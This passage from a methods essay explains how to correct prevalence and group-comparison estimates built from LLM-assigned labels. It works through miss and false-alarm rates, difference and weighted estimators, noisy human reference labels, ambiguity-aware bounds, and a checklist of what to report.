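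When both models share one set of error rates, the correction only divides the raw gap by the denominator. For the first judge, the denominator was 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so the correction increases a wrong gap of 12.7 points to 33. On Gemma's answers it was 0.09, which means the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the first judge's interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

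Small samples make the correction unreliable even when they come from the right population. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two error rates was estimated from three human labels for one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 checked cases for each of two conditions, and the corrected difference between them could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 points.

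Even in a larger check, a few errors can change the corrected figure substantially. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, the model missed 9 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked 3 of the other 94 as similar. If it had then marked 5% of a large collection as similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%. If it had wrongly marked 6 pairs in the check instead of 3, the corrected figure would be zero.

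### Adding the average gap

The other main correction doesn't use the error rates. It takes the model's prevalence over the whole collection and adds the average gap between human and model labels in the sample:

corrected prevalence = model prevalence in all texts + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

A label counts as 1 and no label as 0. In the table, people applied 50 labels and the model applied 90, so the average gap between human and model labels is −40/500, or −8 percentage points. Adding this gap to the model's rate of 18% gives a corrected rate of 10%. This difference estimator is the basis of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods for combining a few human labels with many predictions.

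This correction works only if the sample represents the collection. If half of the 500 posts were hateful, the model would make 25 misses and 25 false alarms, so the average gap would be zero and the "corrected" figure would still be 18%.

The result also has a margin of error. The gap is +1 for the 5 misses, −1 for the 45 false alarms and 0 for the rest, so its average square is 50/500 = 0.10 and its variance is 0.10 − 0.08² = 0.0936. Because the collection is very large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the sample, and the standard error is √(0.0936/500), or 1.37 percentage points. The human labels alone have a variance of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 and a standard error of 1.34 points, so the researcher would have had a slightly more precise estimate without the million model labels.

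A weight on the model's labels fixes this:

corrected prevalence = human prevalence in the sample + *w* × (model prevalence in all texts − model prevalence in the sample)

With *w* = 1 this is the difference estimator, and with *w* = 0 it uses only the human labels. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed *w*, even if the model is biased (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026).

The best weight is the covariance of the human and model labels divided by the variance of the model's labels. Humans and the model apply the label to the same 9% of texts and would overlap on 1.8% by chance, so the covariance is 0.09 − 0.018 = 0.072. The variance of the model's labels is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476, which gives a weight of 0.49. If the model labeled 20% of the sample instead of 18%, the sample would probably contain too many hateful posts, and this weight would lower the human figure by about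 one percentage point.

The variance falls to 0.09 − 0.072²/0.1476 = 0.0549, and the standard error to 1.05 points. A researcher using only human labels would need about 820 of them for the same precision, so using the model reduces the human labeling needed by 39%. That share is the square of the correlation between the human and model labels.

How much a model helps depends on how common the label is. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for 500 texts that both people and the model labeled, with the same error rates of 10%.

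| True prevalence | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Difference estimator | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 1.68 | 1.34 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 1.34 | 1.68 | 1.37 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.68 | 1.41 | 1.34 |

For the rare label, even the best weight saves only about 7% of the human work. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that Rogan and Gladen's correction is less precise than the difference estimator in large samples, unless the model is perfect. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when Rogan and Gladen's correction is more precise than human labels alone. A model with these error rates meets it only when the true prevalence is between 17% and 83%, and a model with both error rates above about 15% never meets it. None of the seven judges they tested on votes between chatbot answers met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

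*Efficient Inference* also tested the corrections on real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rivals, using two older OpenAI models as judges. Each sample had 41 to 49 human labels. The best-weighted correction gave intervals for Claude's win rate that were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan and Gladen's correction. But by a rough calculation, the human labels alone would have given intervals of 23 to 26 points, so using the judges did not reduce the human labeling needed.

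A biased model can thus be corrected and still save few human labels. The saving depends on how closely the model's labels follow the human ones, not on the size of the bias. In an earlier example, a model labeled exactly as many texts as people did but got half of them wrong. Its total needs no correction, yet with the best weight it would save only 20% of the human labels. The model that over-assigns by 80% follows the human labels more closely and would save 39%.

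Sampling posts according to the model's label can help more. If people label 250 posts from the 18% that the model labeled hateful and 250 from the rest, and the researcher weights each group by its share of the collection, the standard error falls to about 0.81 points. Only about three of the second 250 would be hateful, so the usual confidence interval would be rough. Without the weighting, a sample with a disproportionate number of flagged texts makes the label look too common, as in the German TikTok study.

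Keeping the model's probability for each label, instead of a plain yes or no, may also help. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that this choice can affect how precise the corrected estimates are.

### Correcting a comparison

When a study compares groups, correcting them all with the same error rates can widen a false difference. In the earlier example, the true prevalence was 10% in both groups, but the model's labels gave 13.5% and 22.5% because its false alarm rate was 5% in one group and 15% in the other. Correcting both with the average false alarm rate of 10% gives 4.4% and 15.6%, so the false gap grows from 9 points to 11. Correcting each group with its own rate gives 10% for both.

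*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) extends the difference estimator to regressions with a method called design-based supervised learning. Each text starts with the model's label. If people also labeled the text, the method adds the human label minus the model's label, divided by the text's chance of being selected for human labeling. Suppose people label one text in 20. A false alarm in that sample, which the model labeled 1 and people labeled 0, gets the value 1 − 20 = −19. This offsets the roughly 19 false alarms that nobody checked, though it makes no sense as a label for a single text. The researcher then runs the regression on the adjusted values. Across 18 classification tasks, the method had low bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as intended.

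In the test on 2,361 hypotheses, such corrections prevented many false positives but missed more real effects, as expected from the small savings above.

Even when a model labels about the right number of items, its errors can distort a study that uses the label to explain something else. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, examined how three older GPT models labeled offensive posts. Judged against human labels, the models wrongly flagged about 15% of inoffensive posts and missed 34% to 42% of offensive ones. The human labels marked 28% of posts as offensive, and these error rates imply that the models marked 26% to 29%. But if a researcher used the models' labels to compare, say, the number of replies to offensive and inoffensive posts, the difference would appear to be only 44% to 50% of its true size, even if the errors were unrelated to replies.

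In simulations, Bisbee and Spirling could largely undo this shrinkage when the errors were unrelated to the other variables, but otherwise the correction could fail or exaggerate the effect. They also conclude that mislabeling will rarely overturn a finding, which is more optimistic than the results of the large tests on real data. Their simulation for offensive posts used an effect of a full standard deviation, which is so large that mislabeling would not easily hide it.

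### When the human labels are noisy too

Every correction so far moves the model's figure toward what the human annotators would have found, including their mistakes. A single annotator with the average error rates from the moral values study would find loyalty in 13.8% of texts when the true share was 10%. A figure corrected with that annotator's labels would approach 13.8% rather than 10%, however many texts the annotator labeled.

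*Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) makes this objection for regressions on television advertisements. Suppose ads that tell a story really score 5 points higher with viewers. Human coders sometimes disagree about which ads tell a story, and their random errors put some ads in the wrong group. A regression on their labels then estimates the true effect multiplied by the labels' reliability, which is the share of their variation that reflects the concept. With a reliability of 0.6, the estimate is 3 points. If the model's uncorrected labels gave 4 points, correcting them would move the estimate toward 3, further from the true 5. Extra human labels would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 5.

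The paper tested this on 10,489 ads. The model's uncorrected labels sometimes came closer than the human labels did to an estimate adjusted for reliability, especially for the features coders disagreed on most. Such cases were hard to identify from standard validation scores. An earlier version of the work, *(Mis)Measuring the Drivers of Ad Performance* (Overgoor, Knight and Bart, 2025), had concluded that models measure some features of ads poorly. That conclusion is weakest for features whose human labels are least reliable.

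The proposed remedy is to add a second, independent rater. If the two raters' mistakes are unrelated, what their labels have in common should reflect the concept, and a technique called instrumental variables uses only that common part. Adding a rater doesn't help if the two share a habit, such as reading every testimonial as a story, or if both have seen the model's suggestions.

Bisbee and Spirling suggested in 2025 that the newest model could supply the reference labels instead of people. Nakamura and colleagues cite the pair's 2026 working paper, *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard*, among works that question whether human labels deserve that status. But different models make many of the same errors. If the newer model repeated half of the 90 false alarms in the original 1,000-text example and otherwise matched people, it would assign the label to 145 texts, and the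 correction would lower the estimate only to 14.5%.

The objection is strongest when human errors are random and the study estimates an effect. It is weaker when the study measures people's judgement itself, such as how many comments readers find insulting.

### Leaving ambiguous texts open

A second rater doesn't help when both answers are defensible, since no true label exists for the correction to recover. For such texts, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range, which they call ambiguity-aware bounds:

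lowest prevalence = share of texts that clearly carry the label

highest prevalence = lowest prevalence + share of ambiguous texts

Suppose that 70 of 1,000 texts are clearly hateful and 80 are ambiguous. The share labeled hateful can then reasonably range from 7% to 15%, depending on how people label the ambiguous texts. People who label 30 of them hateful, for example, report 10%. If a model labels 180 texts hateful, or 18%, at least 30 of those labels are wrong on any defensible reading.

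Researchers can estimate the share of ambiguous texts without reading the whole collection. Several models label every text, and their disagreement is a rough sign of ambiguity. People then check a random sample, and the difference estimator uses their judgments to correct the models' estimate. Nakamura and colleagues advise calling a text ambiguous when in doubt, because missing an ambiguous text makes the range too narrow.

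The range widens quickly when groups are compared. If 30% of one country's speeches and 22% of another's clearly carry a label, and a further 12% of each are ambiguous, the difference could be anywhere from −4 to +20 percentage points. The team found a similar result when it used 4,525 passages from United Nations speeches in a regression on which countries present climate change as a security threat. People judged 24 of 200 sampled passages ambiguous. The models' uncorrected labels and design-based supervised learning both gave much more precise estimates, but other defensible labels could reverse the sign of an effect.

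These bounds are deliberately cautious. To get −4 points, an annotator would have to withhold the label from every ambiguous speech by the first country and apply it to every ambiguous speech by the second. That would not happen under a consistent codebook unless the two countries' speeches were ambiguous in different ways. A researcher could also report the difference under a strict rule and under a lenient one. In this example both give 8 points, which suggests the direction of the difference is more certain than the bounds imply.

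### What to report

Readers can judge a study's model labels, and redo the correction, if it reports the following:

- The exact model version, the dates of use, the settings, and the full prompt and codebook.
- Who made the human labels, how they settled disagreements, and whether they had seen the model's answers.
- How the researchers chose the texts that both people and the model labeled.
- The prevalence of each label according to each person, the combined reference and the model, all on the same texts.
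- The miss rate and the false alarm rate, with the counts behind them.
- Both error rates again for every group that the study compares.
- The estimate before and after correction, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the correction, and the share of texts that people found ambiguous.
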